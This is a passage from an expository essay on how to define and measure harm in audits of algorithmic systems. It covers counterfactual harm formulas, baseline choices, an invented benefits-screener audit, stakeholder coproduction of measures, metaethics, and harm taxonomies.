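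Harm can be reduced with little loss of benefit. In a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues found that a slightly lower dose than the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) gives an invented example in which four patients each choose between surgery and medication twice. Choosing surgery both times gives the best total outcome, 30, but in half of the cases it leaves patients worse off than medication would have. Choosing surgery only the first time gives 29 and halves the harm rate. Neither result shows how often real systems allow such a favorable trade-off.

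The harm of 0.1 from treatment 2 also depends on Richens and colleagues' assumption that the allergy is unrelated to whether a patient would have recovered untreated. If everyone with the allergy would have recovered, the harm is 0.2, and if none of them would have, it is 0. A trial could not distinguish these cases. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) notes that even randomised trials generally can't identify the share of patients that a treatment harms. Trials of the two treatments would give identical recovery rates, so the calculated difference in harm depends entirely on knowledge of how the drugs work.

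### A default utility instead of a default action

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) objects to using a default action as the baseline. Suppose a doctor prescribes the drug recommended by clinical guidelines, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction that is far worse than her illness. If following the guidelines is the default action, the formula compares the prescription with itself and gives a harm of zero, even though the doctor clearly harmed her.

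Richens and colleagues reply that any action is trivially harmless compared with itself. Someone who wants to know how dangerous the drug is should compare it with no treatment. This is a fair answer, but it makes the result depend heavily on the choice of baseline, and a developer could report zero harm by making its existing system the default.

Beckers and colleagues propose a different definition. An action harms someone if both of these conditions hold:

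1. Her actual utility is below a default utility, d, which is roughly how well off she could expect to be.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The second condition uses contrastive causation, which concerns why one thing happened rather than another. It also lets the researcher hold some facts fixed while changing the action, which helps with preemption. If u is the person's actual utility and u′ is her utility in the better outcome, the amount of harm is max{0, min(d, u′) − u}. When several alternatives qualify, the largest amount counts.

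Their example of a self-driving car shows the difference. The car finds a stationary vehicle ahead on a motorway and will hit it in eight seconds, but the driver, Bob, needs ten seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him. If it had done nothing, the collision would have injured him much more severely. Let Bob's utility be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 after hitting the fence and 0 after hitting the vehicle.

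If the default action is to do nothing, the formula of Richens and colleagues gives max{0, 0 − 0.5} = 0, so the car did not harm Bob. Beckers and colleagues set the default utility at 1. They hold fixed that Bob's car never hit the stationary vehicle, so he would have been unhurt if the car had not swerved. The swerve therefore caused his injury, and the harm is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

They reserve the term "strict harm" for cases where the alternative would not have been worse, so the manufacturer can say that its car harmed Bob but not strictly. Bob disagrees because he thinks he could have steered around the vehicle if the car had alerted him. If he is right about his driving, and if alerting him counts as one of the car's options, the car strictly harmed him. The definition doesn't settle this argument, but it shows that the two sides disagree about what the car could have done.

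Holding facts fixed can also produce strange results. Richens and colleagues imagine an officer who decides not to swim out to a drowning soldier. An enemy sniper then shoots the soldier. If the officer had attempted a rescue, a second sniper would have shot the soldier instead. But if we hold fixed the fact that the second sniper did not fire, a rescue would have saved him. The definition therefore implies that the officer harmed the soldier, even though the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

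The two definitions give different harm rates for the same treatments. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern conclude that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%, whereas the other definition gives 0 and 10%. They compare each treatment with the other as well as with no treatment. Of the 20% who die on treatment 1, 80% would have survived treatment 2, which gives 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The 20% harmed by treatment 2 are all the patients it kills, presumably including people the disease would have killed anyway.

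Richens and colleagues object that medicine usually measures a drug's harms against a placebo, not against whatever would have been best for each patient. Their figures count the people who would have done better with no treatment. The figures from Beckers and colleagues are closer to a count of the people who did worse than they could have because the doctor didn't know which treatment suited them. Both are worth knowing, but "the share of people harmed" is hard to interpret if auditors don't specify which they mean.

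### How minimising harm can go in a circle

Many studies measure harm more simply, as the share of people who do worse than they would have under the baseline. In their critique *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) show that this measure can rank a doctor's treatment options in a circle, with A less harmful than B, B less harmful than C, and C less harmful than A.

They invent three options for patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active. They rank the possible outcomes from 1 (death within a year) to 6 (a cure without side effects) and use the rank as the utility.

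| Option | Outcomes, with utility in brackets | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1); 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2); 1/2 recover with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3); 1/6 recover without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

Suppose a doctor switches to a new option whenever it helps at least as many patients as it harms.

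- Strong antibiotics help between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients compared with no treatment and harm the rest, so the doctor switches to them.
- Weak antibiotics help between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients compared with strong ones, so the doctor switches again.
- But weak antibiotics harm between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients compared with no treatment.

The doctor has followed the rule at each step but ended up with a treatment that compares badly with the starting point. The treatments are like a set of trick dice in which each die usually beats the next and the last usually beats the first. The shares are ranges because a trial would not show how the same patient would fare under each treatment. For example, the sixth of patients who would have died untreated might be among those whom strong antibiotics cure, or among those who develop resistant tuberculosis.

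Sawant and Stensrud argue that the circle arises because the measure ignores the size of each harm. Saving a patient from death counts the same as sparing her some side effects. They add that the problem cannot arise when there are only two possible outcomes, such as living and dying.

This is a good reason not to rank options by the number of people they harm, but it is a weaker objection to the formula of Richens and colleagues, which includes the size of each loss. All three options have an expected utility of 3.5, so by the theorem, expected benefit equals expected harm in every pair, and the formula does not produce the circle. An auditor who counts the people harmed by each new version of a system compared with the last still faces the problem, because every update could pass while the latest version harms most users compared with the original.

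#### The interventionist alternative

Sawant and Stensrud prefer a definition they call interventionist harm. An option is harmful if it lowers the average utility of the population compared with the existing standard:

E[U(new option)] − E[U(existing standard)] < 0

This requires no claims about what would have happened to any particular person. A randomised trial can measure both averages, and comparing options by their averages can't produce a circular ranking.

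Under the interventionist definition, however, one person's gain can cancel another's loss. Treatments 1 and 2 both raise the recovery rate from 50% to 80%, so neither causes interventionist harm and the definition does not distinguish them. Similarly, if a company updates a hiring tool so that it rejects different qualified people, but no more of them than before, and each rejection is equally bad for the person rejected, the update causes no interventionist harm. An auditor therefore cannot use this measure to find out whether an improvement left some people worse off.

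The ranking also depends on the utilities. Sawant and Stensrud try two other scales that keep the outcomes in the same order:

| Utilities, from death to a full cure | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

On the first scale, strong antibiotics are best and no treatment is worst, and the second scale reverses the order. The scales differ mainly in how bad they rate living with latent tuberculosis, which a trial can't measure.

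### An invented audit of a benefits screener

The following example and its figures are fictional. A government office uses an AI system to screen applications for a disability benefit, and the system wrongly refuses 8% of eligible applicants. The clerks who used to do the job wrongly refused 12%. A process in which a second person rereads every file would wrongly refuse 3%.

The system refuses 800 of 10,000 eligible applicants. The table compares this with several baselines. For each baseline, the last column gives the share of eligible applicants whom the system refuses but who would have received the benefit under that baseline.

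| Baseline | Refusals under the baseline | Change with the system | Share who lose out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerks | 1,200 | 400 fewer | 0 to 8% |
| The careful process | 300 | 500 more | 5 to 8% |
| Paying everyone who applies | 0 | 800 more | 8% |
| Having no such benefit | 10,000 | 9,200 fewer | 0 |
| The system itself | 800 | None | 0 |

The system makes a third fewer wrongful refusals than the clerks did, but more than twice as many as a careful process would. The office can truthfully cite the first comparison, and a claimants' group can cite the second. The clerks are the right baseline for deciding whether to go back to the old arrangement, and the careful process is better for deciding whether the office is doing enough. An audit that reports only one comparison will mislead people who are making the other decision.

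"Doing nothing" is an ambiguous baseline because it could mean paying everyone without checking or paying nobody. The definition by Beckers and colleagues uses a default utility instead. If the law entitles these applicants to the money, the default is plausibly the utility of someone who gets it. Every wrongful refusal then counts as harm, and the answer is 8% however bad the clerks were.

#### Why the share who lose out is only a range

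The system causes 400 fewer wrongful refusals than the clerks, but this does not show how many people the change hurt. If the clerks would also have refused all 800 people the system wrongly refuses, nobody lost out and 400 people gained. If the clerks would have paid all 800, then 800 people lost out and 1,200 gained. The wrongful refusal rates are the same in both cases, 8% for the system and 12% for the clerks, so they show only that between 0 and 8% of people lost out.

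Assigning applicants at random to the system or the clerks would not help, because each applicant would still get only one decision. An auditor could assume that the two make unrelated mistakes, in which case the clerks would have paid 88% of the 800, so 704 people lost out. That estimate is probably too high, because an incomplete file is likely to confuse both. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of plausible correlations between the two outcomes and checking how much the estimate changes.

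Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, studied systems that narrow down the answers a human expert can choose from. They count it as harm when an expert who would have been right alone gets the answer wrong with the system's help. To estimate how often this happens, they needed an assumption that they call natural but unverifiable. With a weaker assumption, which experiments can check, they could put bounds on the frequency. They also found a trade-off between making people more accurate and avoiding this kind of harm.

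Unlike doctors, an auditor of paperwork can have clerks decide a sample of the same files without seeing the system's answers. This would show fairly directly how much the clerks' decisions overlap with the system's. The result would still be imperfect, because clerks may be more careful when they know they are being tested, and the same clerk might decide differently on another day.

Dividing people into groups can also narrow the range. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* develops this method for medical treatments. Suppose one in ten eligible applicants has no fixed address. The system refuses 44% of them and 4% of everyone else, which is still 8% overall, while the clerks refused 12% of both groups. Then the system must have refused at least 44 − 12 = 32% of the applicants without an address whom the clerks would have approved. That is 3.2% of all eligible applicants,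 so the range narrows to between 3.2% and 8%.

The system is still better than the clerks on average, but it has become much worse for people without an address. Beckers and colleagues make a related point in *Quantifying Harm*. Two policies that each do the same amount of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000 have the same total harm, but most people would feel quite differently about them if one policy's victims all came from a poor minority and the other's were random.

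### What the mathematics leaves open

The baseline is the most obvious input that someone has to choose. Richens and colleagues leave the choice to whoever applies the formula, and consider this flexibility an advantage. Beckers and colleagues likewise expect reasonable people to disagree about the default utility. In their example, a customer decides not to tip a waiter. He has plausibly harmed the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects a tip. The formula is the same in both places, but the default utility depends on local custom.

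The utilities matter just as much. Comparing 800 refusals with 1,200 treats every refusal as equally bad. Suppose the system mostly refuses people who need the benefit to pay their rent, while the clerks mostly refused people with other income. If each refusal by the system reduces utility by 10 units on average, and each refusal by the clerks reduced it by 5, the system does 8,000 units of harm and the clerks did 6,000, even though the system makes fewer mistakes.

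Someone must also decide whose utility to use. Beckers and colleagues note that when a parent refuses a child ice cream, one might use the parent's view of what is good for the child instead of the child's own. For the screener, an auditor has to choose between the value applicants say the benefit has for them and the value an official scale assigns to it. The auditor also has to decide whether to count taxpayers, who lose money when the system pays ineligible people. If only eligible applicants count, paying everyone looks like the ideal policy.

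An auditor may also have to choose which effects of an action to include. Richens and colleagues give two stories with identical causal models. In one, Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which prevents a more skilful thief from stealing two. In the other, she shoots Bob dead because someone is about to torture him to death. Most people would say she harmed Bob by robbing him but not by shooting him. To get both answers, Richens and colleagues ignore Alice's effect on the other criminal in the first story and include it in the second. They give sensible reasons for each choice, but because the equations are the same in both stories, an auditor cannot use them to tell which choice is right.

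The fixed view has a strong case on when to make these choices, whoever makes them. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for pricing the risks that AI agents create, writes the default action into the contract beforehand, so an operator can't wait for the bill and then pick the default that makes its harm look smallest. The benefits office has the same temptation, since the clerks' 12% makes its system look good. Even if the office and the claimants negotiate every input, they should do so before either has seen the refusal rates.

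## Deciding who settles the value judgements

Before the benefits office and the claimants negotiate the inputs to a harm calculation, they need to know which ones are negotiable. The system refused 800 eligible people, and neither side can bargain over that number. But deciding how much worse a refusal is for someone who needs the money for rent requires a value judgement. An auditor could make that judgement alone, take it from a legislature or a developer, or make it together with the claimants.

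### Why data do not settle what counts as harm

A thick concept describes and evaluates at once. Someone who calls a guard cruel both says that he willingly caused suffering and condemns him for it. "Bad" is a thin concept because calling an act bad condemns it without describing it in much detail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, philosophers have used thick concepts to ask whether facts and values are distinct and whether ethical claims can be objective.

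Alexandrova and Fabian (2022), in *Democratising Measurement*, borrow a definition from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. A concept is thick if it meets three conditions:

- Facts guide people in applying it.
- Applying it supports conclusions about what to do.
- What unites the things it covers is their relation to people's interests or values.

Alexandrova and Fabian apply this definition to wellbeing, but it also fits harm. An auditor needs facts to show that a screening system harmed an applicant, and that finding is a reason to change the system. A missed rent payment, a humiliating interview and a six-month wait have little in common except that they are bad for the applicant.

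Measuring harm involves choices that the evidence does not settle. Ohnesorge (2025), in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, calls a choice value-laden if the evidence does not force it and it has morally significant consequences. The choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit is not value-laden because it has no such consequences. An example of a value-laden choice is whether to assign the carbon emissions from making a phone to the country that produced it or the country that bought it. Both methods are purely descriptive, but they lead to different conclusions about which country should cut its emissions.

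The auditor of the benefits screener faces a similar choice about delays. Records can show how many applicants waited six months and how many of them borrowed money or fell ill, but not how long a wait has to be before it is as bad as a refusal. The auditor could ask applicants, but someone would still have to decide how much their answers should count and how to combine them when they differ.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2016) covers two arguments about thick concepts that have different implications for audits. Philippa Foot argued, using the example of rudeness, that behaviour is rude, roughly, if it causes offence by showing a lack of respect. Someone who agrees that a remark did this cannot sensibly deny that it was rude. If "demeaning" works the same way, an auditor can establish as a matter of fact that a chatbot's answer is demeaning.

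John McDowell doubted that people could master such words by learning only the descriptive part. An outsider who did not see why a community cared about the concept could memorise its past uses but would not know how to apply it to new cases. A program that searches for insulting words has this problem because it will find none in a list of Ethiopian stews. A language model may judge the list better because it has learned from text by people who use the concept, but its verdicts then depend on those people's values.

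### Three ways to settle a definition

Alexandrova and Fabian think researchers who measure something like wellbeing have three options, and auditors of harm have much the same ones.

One option is to turn the thick concept into a technical term. The philosopher Ernest Nagel pointed out that a scientist can report that an animal is anaemic, by an agreed definition, without judging whether anaemia is bad. An auditor could likewise define a harmful answer as one that a particular program flags. Alexandrova and Fabian accept this approach in highly theoretical research far from any application. In research closer to policy, they think it lets scientists avoid their responsibility to anticipate how others will misuse the results. If a developer announces that an audit found no harm, few customers will understand this to mean that the program flagged nothing.

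Researchers can also make the value judgement themselves and defend it openly. Some economists defend surveys of life satisfaction as democratic, because each person can judge her life by whatever she considers important. Alexandrova and Fabian object that nobody asked the public whether life satisfaction captures what they mean by wellbeing, or whether a ten-point scale can represent it. They think it takes "some hubris" for researchers to settle such a question alone, but they make an exception for findings that hold under any definition. For example, researchers can report that a chatbot recommended a lethal dose without first consulting patients about what counts as harm.

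Alexandrova and Fabian prefer to decide with the people concerned, at least for research that influences policy. They argue on political grounds that whoever defines wellbeing for a government gains some power over other people's lives, and that this power needs more justification than expertise alone provides. Their method, which they call coproduction, involves sharing power and responsibility among members of the public, who know what their own lives are like; professionals who deliver services; and researchers who know about theories and measurement. All three groups can help define the concept, build a scale and decide how to collect answers, though they will not know equally much about each task.

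It is less clear who the people concerned are. Ohnesorge contrasts this approach with the philosopher Andrew Schroeder's, which would rely on the values of the whole democratic public. Schroeder worries that people will trust science less if researchers adapt their measures to particular groups. For the benefits screener, his approach gives both taxpayers and claimants a say. It also supports the fixed view, because a legislature that has defined who is entitled to a benefit has already settled some of the value judgements democratically. An auditor who applies that definition to every system is therefore not simply imposing her own opinion.

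### How a charity defined thriving

Alexandrova and Fabian tested coproduction with Turn2us, a British charity that gives grants and benefits advice to people in financial hardship. Turn2us wanted to know what thriving means for such people and whether its work helps them to thrive. The project went as follows:

1. Turn2us sent a survey to its newsletter's readers and received 1,550 responses. It asked what thriving meant to them, what they thought of standard theories of wellbeing, and what others misunderstood about people in their circumstances.
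2. The charity set up a working group of four people with experience of hardship, five staff and three academics. It paid the people with experience of hardship for their time, and the chair drew up rules to stop anyone from dominating.
3. Members interviewed people from the other groups about what thriving meant to them. They held 23 interviews.
4. The academics looked for themes in the interviews, and the whole group debated and revised the results until it agreed on a preliminary theory.
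5. The charity's board commented on the theory. Twelve more people with experience of hardship then examined it at a workshop, where most of their suggestions concerned wording and presentation.
6. Turn2us put the final report to its newsletter's readers in a second survey.

The theory, which the charity Turn2us published in *Our Model of Thriving*, has three parts: means, process and outcomes. Means include money and health, process is finding out what kind of life suits you, and outcomes include supportive relationships. People with experience of hardship said little about happiness or pleasure, so a questionnaire about mood would have missed much of what mattered to them. Turn2us had already found that standard wellbeing questions barely registered the changes its help made. Longer surveys about people's opportunities were too much to ask of someone desperate for money.

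The project shows that coproducing a definition is feasible, but it is weaker evidence about coproducing a measure. When Alexandrova and Fabian wrote, the group had some possible questions but no validated scale. Only 17 people answered the second survey, though they mostly approved of the report. The academics coded the interviews, partly because the members with experience of hardship did not want to. One coder had already published a theory of wellbeing that rejects defining it by mood or life satisfaction, so his views may have influenced the finding about happiness.

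Alexandrova and Fabian concede that the method may not suit national statistics, which cover a much larger and more varied population. The same problem arises with a general chatbot, since twelve people cannot speak for hundreds of millions of users. The method suits the benefits screener better because the screener makes one kind of decision about a group that an auditor can identify.

### The objection from earthquakes

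Ohnesorge objects that a measure people have shaped around their values may never become properly quantitative. By "properly quantitative" he means that scientists can justify using at least an interval scale, on which equal differences in the numbers stand for equal differences in the thing measured. Celsius is an interval scale because a rise from 10 to 15 degrees is the same change in temperature as a rise from 20 to 25. A scale that only puts things in order, such as "mild, moderate, severe", is ordinal.

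His evidence comes from the history of seismology. Early scales measured an earthquake's intensity, meaning how strongly it shook a particular place and its effects there. The Rossi-Forel scale had ten levels, with criteria that included seismograph readings, "general panic" and "great disaster". Scientists often designed intensity scales with people who lived in earthquake zones, and residents sent in reports of what they had seen. Maps of the results helped show where people should not build.

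Nobody could show that the step from level 3 to level 5 was the same size as the step from 7 to 9. The criteria also conflicted, so the same earthquake in the same town could get one level for its damage and another for the residents' reactions.

In 1935 Charles Richter published a scale of magnitude, which gives each earthquake a single number:

M = log₁₀(A / A₀)

Here A is the largest wave that a seismograph records at some distance from the earthquake, and A₀ is the wave that a standard small earthquake would produce at the same distance. Keiiti Aki later linked seismograph records to the earthquake's moment, which measures what happens at the fault itself:

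moment = rigidity of the rock × area of the fault that slipped × distance it slipped

Different instruments in different regions give consistent values for the moment, and scientists have used it to discover details of the Earth's interior.

| | Intensity | Magnitude and moment |
|---|---|---|
| What it describes | Shaking and its effects at a place | The size of the earthquake at its source |
| Values per earthquake | One for each place | One |
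| Evidence | Instruments and residents' reports | Instruments and physical models |
| Main use | Finding and reducing local danger | Comparing earthquakes and studying the Earth |

Ohnesorge concludes that seismologists could quantify earthquake size only by changing what "size" meant and leaving out residents' concerns. If this is common, people who want to align measures with the values of those affected will often have to give up quantifying. He adds that projects like the one with Turn2us do not answer the objection, because nobody has shown that wellbeing can be measured on an interval scale.

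One successful case is weak evidence for a claim about what happens frequently, and later developments in this case support the other side. Magnitude was of little use for predicting which streets would be damaged, and seismologists in this century have revived intensity scales based on residents' reports. Ohnesorge acknowledges this and does not recommend twentieth-century seismology as a model. He wants a standard of legitimacy that lets scientists depart from people's values while they build a measure, as long as the measure eventually serves those people.

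#### What kind of scale an audit needs

Much of an auditor's work does not require an interval scale. She can detect that a chatbot stereotypes its users without any scale of severity, and she can count wrongful refusals once she has defined them. If one system causes fewer minor, fewer serious and fewer grave harms than another, she needs only an ordinal scale to say which is better.

Ohnesorge's objection matters when an auditor adds up harms of different severity. Whether ten minor harms and one grave one are worse than four serious ones depends on the score given to each level of severity. As with the invented tuberculosis treatments, two sets of scores can keep the levels in the same order and still give opposite answers. Richens and colleagues' formula for counterfactual harm has the same weakness, because it subtracts one utility from another and averages the results, which an auditor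 who has only ranked the outcomes cannot justify.

A panel of affected people could agree on scores, for example by discussing how many minor harms they would accept to avoid a grave one. Ohnesorge could fairly reply that the panel has not measured anything. But a court can use a fixed table to compensate injured people consistently without claiming to have discovered that a thumb is worth exactly twice as much as a finger. An audit can use agreed scores in the same way if the auditor reports them as a decision.

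### When the measure drifts away from the harm

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, by Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, describes how a measure can become disconnected from the harm it stands for. The paper uses "impact" more narrowly than usual, to mean a measured effect that lets one organisation hold another to account. An environmental assessment, for instance, compares the pollution in a river with the level expected without a building project. It does not measure the harms, which are illness, inedible crops and the loss of a clean place to swim.

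Metcalf and colleagues say that people construct impacts, but this does not make impacts imaginary. Pollution in a river, for example, is real, and people decided to measure it because they needed something that a developer and a regulator could both act on. The danger is that everyone starts to treat the measure as the harm.

In 2018 the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility assessed Facebook's effect on human rights in Myanmar. Critics had accused the platform of playing a key role in a conflict that drove 650,000 Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh. The consultants went through a list of internationally recognised rights and found effects on security, privacy and freedom of expression. Under security, they noted that Facebook might fail to remove accounts that incited violence. Metcalf and colleagues note that the assessment never mentioned the refugee crisis that had prompted it.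 The consultants left it out even though they had applied the accepted framework consistently.

A tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, helps officials decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. It predicts whether someone will report the child again if officials do not investigate, and whether the authorities will place the child in foster care if they do. Virginia Eubanks, a critic of the tool, points out that neither outcome is abuse. A child whom nobody reports can be in great danger, and a family can lose a child because of an official's prejudice. An auditor who checks only whether the predictions come true could rate the tool highly for reproducing past unfairness.

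Metcalf and colleagues think that checking the measure against the harms themselves leads to a regress. To know whether an assessment is adequate, we need to know whether it detects the possible harms, but we find those harms by carrying out an assessment. They argue that regulators, companies, independent investigators and affected people can stop the regress only by reaching a consensus in front of a body with the authority to demand changes. None of them has enough knowledge or authority to stop it alone.

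That account explains well how an audit can legitimately end, but consensus does not guarantee a complete list of harms. Metcalf and colleagues mention that regulators once permitted levels of lead exposure that turned out to impair children's thinking and behaviour. Consulting more people at the time might have helped, but parents could not see the damage either.

### Audits as negotiations over standards

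Geiger, Tandon and colleagues (2024), in *Making Algorithms Public*, go further and treat the audit itself as an occasion for negotiation. They borrow the sociologist Bruno Latour's distinction between matters of fact and matters of concern. An audit about a matter of fact is meant to settle a specific question, such as whether a coin is biased. An audit about a matter of concern also lets people dispute what the question should be, for example by asking whether the issue should be decided by a coin toss at all.

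Of the four audits compared, *Gender Shades* was the most successful by its own standard. It found that facial analysis software was least accurate for women with darker skin. The companies did not dispute the findings, and two years later a follow-up found no significant differences in the systems first tested. However, some critics did not want the police to have facial recognition even if it was accurate.

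An audit of COMPAS, which predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, led to a dispute about the standard itself. The news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool was almost twice as likely to label Black defendants high risk by mistake. The developer replied that a given score meant the same chance of rearrest whatever the defendant's race. Both can be true, as these invented figures show:

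| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Later rearrested | 500 | 250 |
| Labelled high risk | 600 | 300 |
| Labelled high risk and rearrested | 400 | 200 |
| Share of high-risk labels that were right | 67% | 67% |
| Share of those not rearrested who were labelled high risk | 40% | 13% |

The tool also catches 80% of the people who are rearrested in each group. Let p be the share of the group who are rearrested, v the share of high-risk labels that are right and s the share of rearrested people the tool catches. Then the share of harmless people whom it labels high risk is

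p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × s

If v and s are the same for both groups but p differs, this share must differ too, unless the tool raises no false alarms. More data cannot remove the conflict. People have to decide which inequality matters more, and whether an arrest is good evidence of a crime when the police may watch one group more closely.

The audit of Pymetrics, which screens job applicants using games, had a narrower scope. The auditors checked for bias using the four-fifths rule and passed the system, but they only compared men with women and ethnic groups with one another, not combinations such as Black women. Suppose a tool selects 40% of White men, 50% of White women, 50% of Black men and 30% of Black women, with equal numbers in each group. It selects 45% of men and 40% of women, and 45% of White and 40% of Black applicants, so it passes both comparisons. But it selects Black women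 at three-fifths the rate of White women and Black men, which is below the four-fifths threshold. The auditors said that the relevant US regulators did not recognise such combinations, while critics pointed to places that prohibit this kind of discrimination.

Geiger and colleagues' last example is ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that alerts police to gunshots. The company resisted a full audit, so campaigners used police records and found that 86% of responses to alerts ended with no reported crime. The company replied that a gun crime could still have taken place. Geiger and colleagues accept that this dispute did not produce direct change, but say it helped communities organise.

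They grant that audits about matters of fact can work where there is strong consensus about the system, the standard and the purpose. They offer persuasive evidence that auditors often assume this consensus when it doesn't exist. But their measure of success is too generous. If an audit succeeds whenever it gets people to argue about an institution, hardly any controversial audit can fail. An applicant whom a system has wrongly refused needs someone to settle her case, even if the public is still debating whether the system should exist.

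### Whether agreement can make something harmful

Negotiation might help people find out what is harmful, or it might make things harmful that weren't harmful before. This is a question in metaethics, the study of what ethical claims are about and what, if anything, makes them true.

Realists think that ethical truths do not depend on anyone's opinion. Russ Shafer-Landau defends this view in *Moral Realism* (2003), arguing that even an ideal observer's endorsement does not make a moral standard true. A realist about harm can accept that an insult harms someone by upsetting her, but denies that people's opinions make being upset bad for a person. Realists can easily explain how a whole society can overlook a harm, but they have more trouble explaining how people detect ethical truths, or who is right when well-informed people still disagree.

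On another view, harm depends on the responses that suitable people would have. John McDowell, in "Values and Secondary Qualities" (1985), compared values with colours, which we can understand only in terms of how things look to us but can still be wrong about. He added that a value merits the response it gets. David Lewis proposed in "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989) that, roughly, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which include imagining it as fully as possible. Applied to harm, this means a state is harmful if people who vividly understood it would regard it as bad for the person in it. It is hard to say which people are suitable without already assuming what counts as harm.

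Constructivists think ethical truths come from a procedure of reasoning or agreement. In "Kantian Constructivism in Moral Theory" (1980), John Rawls derived principles of justice from what free and equal people would choose under fair conditions. Jürgen Habermas holds that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept it in a discussion free from coercion, and he wants people to hold such discussions rather than imagine them. Both wrote about justice or moral norms, so a constructivist about harm has to explain why the same approach should determine what is bad for a person.

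These views give consultation different roles:

| What makes something harmful | What consulting people does | Can a real consultation be wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts independent of opinion | Provides evidence | Yes |
| The responses of suitable people | Provides evidence, if participants understand the case | Yes |
| What people would agree under fair conditions | Provides evidence of what they would agree | Yes |
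| What people actually agree under fair conditions | Creates the harm | No, if conditions were fair |

#### A harm before it had a name

Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) describes a case that helps distinguish discovering a harm from creating one. In the 1970s Carmita Wood worked at Cornell University, where a professor repeatedly touched her against her will. She developed physical symptoms from the stress, failed to get a transfer and resigned. When she applied for unemployment insurance, she could not find words for what had happened and gave personal reasons for leaving, and officials rejected her claim. Other women then compared their experiences with hers, found them similar and settled on the name "sexual harassment".

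Fricker calls Wood's difficulty in explaining herself a hermeneutical injustice. It occurs when someone cannot make sense of an important experience, or cannot make others understand it, because people like her have had too little influence on the concepts everyone shares. The professor lacked the concept too, but this did not disadvantage him.

The women discovered a harm when they compared their stories. Wood had already lost her health and her job before anyone had a name for the cause. Naming it created a complaint that others could recognise and, eventually, a basis for legal claims. It may also have distressed women who now saw their own past differently. But it is very hard to believe that the harassment became harmful only when the group agreed on a term, because Wood would then have had nothing to complain about when she resigned.

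The case of Cha's user, who came to object to the food suggestions, is less clear, but an auditor could ask how the suggestions affected her before she learned about microaggressions. If she had already felt uneasy, or had begun to hide her background from the chatbot, learning the word probably helped her recognise a harm she was already suffering.

Cha's case for consulting users does not depend on whether consultation determines what counts as harm or only reveals it. Auditors may be unable to find some harms without talking to the people who suffer them, just as a doctor usually has to ask a patient where it hurts, but it does not follow that the conversation makes them harms. The argument from legitimacy also holds, since claimants, like a jury, can have the final say without being infallible.

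The view that actual agreement determines what counts as harm is harder to defend when some of the people affected were not consulted. Suppose the auditor of the benefits screener invites no applicants without a fixed address, and the group agrees that the system's demand for proof of address is harmless. A constructivist can reply that the discussion was unfair and therefore doesn't count. But if those applicants were still harmed, the harm cannot depend on an agreement that nobody has reached. It must depend on something else, such as what a fair discussion would have concluded, and the actual discussion is then only evidence of what is harmful. If the group calls the demand harmless but the office's records show that applicants are losing their benefits because of it, the auditor has good reason to find those applicants and repeat the discussion with them.

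## Drawing up the list of harms to look for

The benefits office and the claimants might agree on how bad a wrongful refusal is, but never think to check whether the screener exposes applicants' medical records. A harm taxonomy, an organised list of kinds of harm, helps prevent such oversights. Auditors use it as a checklist when they decide what to test, and later to label their findings so that others can count and compare them.

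A good checklist can be long and repetitive, because looking for the same harm twice takes little extra effort. The labels used to sort findings need to be few and distinct, or two people will classify the same finding differently. Most published taxonomies try to serve as both checklist and labels, which explains some of their awkwardness.

### Allocative, representational and other harms

Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms they found into five categories. The last column of the table below applies each category to the invented benefits screener.

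| Category | Kinds of harm it includes | What an auditor of the screener might check |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Stereotyping, demeaning, erasing or alienating social groups; denying people the chance to identify themselves; treating social categories as facts of nature | Whether the form forces applicants into descriptions that don't fit them |
| Allocative | Lost opportunities and economic loss | Whether the system refuses some groups more often than others |
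| Quality-of-service | Alienation, extra work and lost benefits for groups whom the system serves badly | Whether people writing in a second language have to apply more than once |
| Interpersonal | Loss of control, violence that technology makes easier, damage to health and wellbeing, and privacy violations | Whether the system exposes medical records |
| Societal | Damage to information, culture, politics, the economy and the environment | Whether eligible people lose faith in the office and stop applying |

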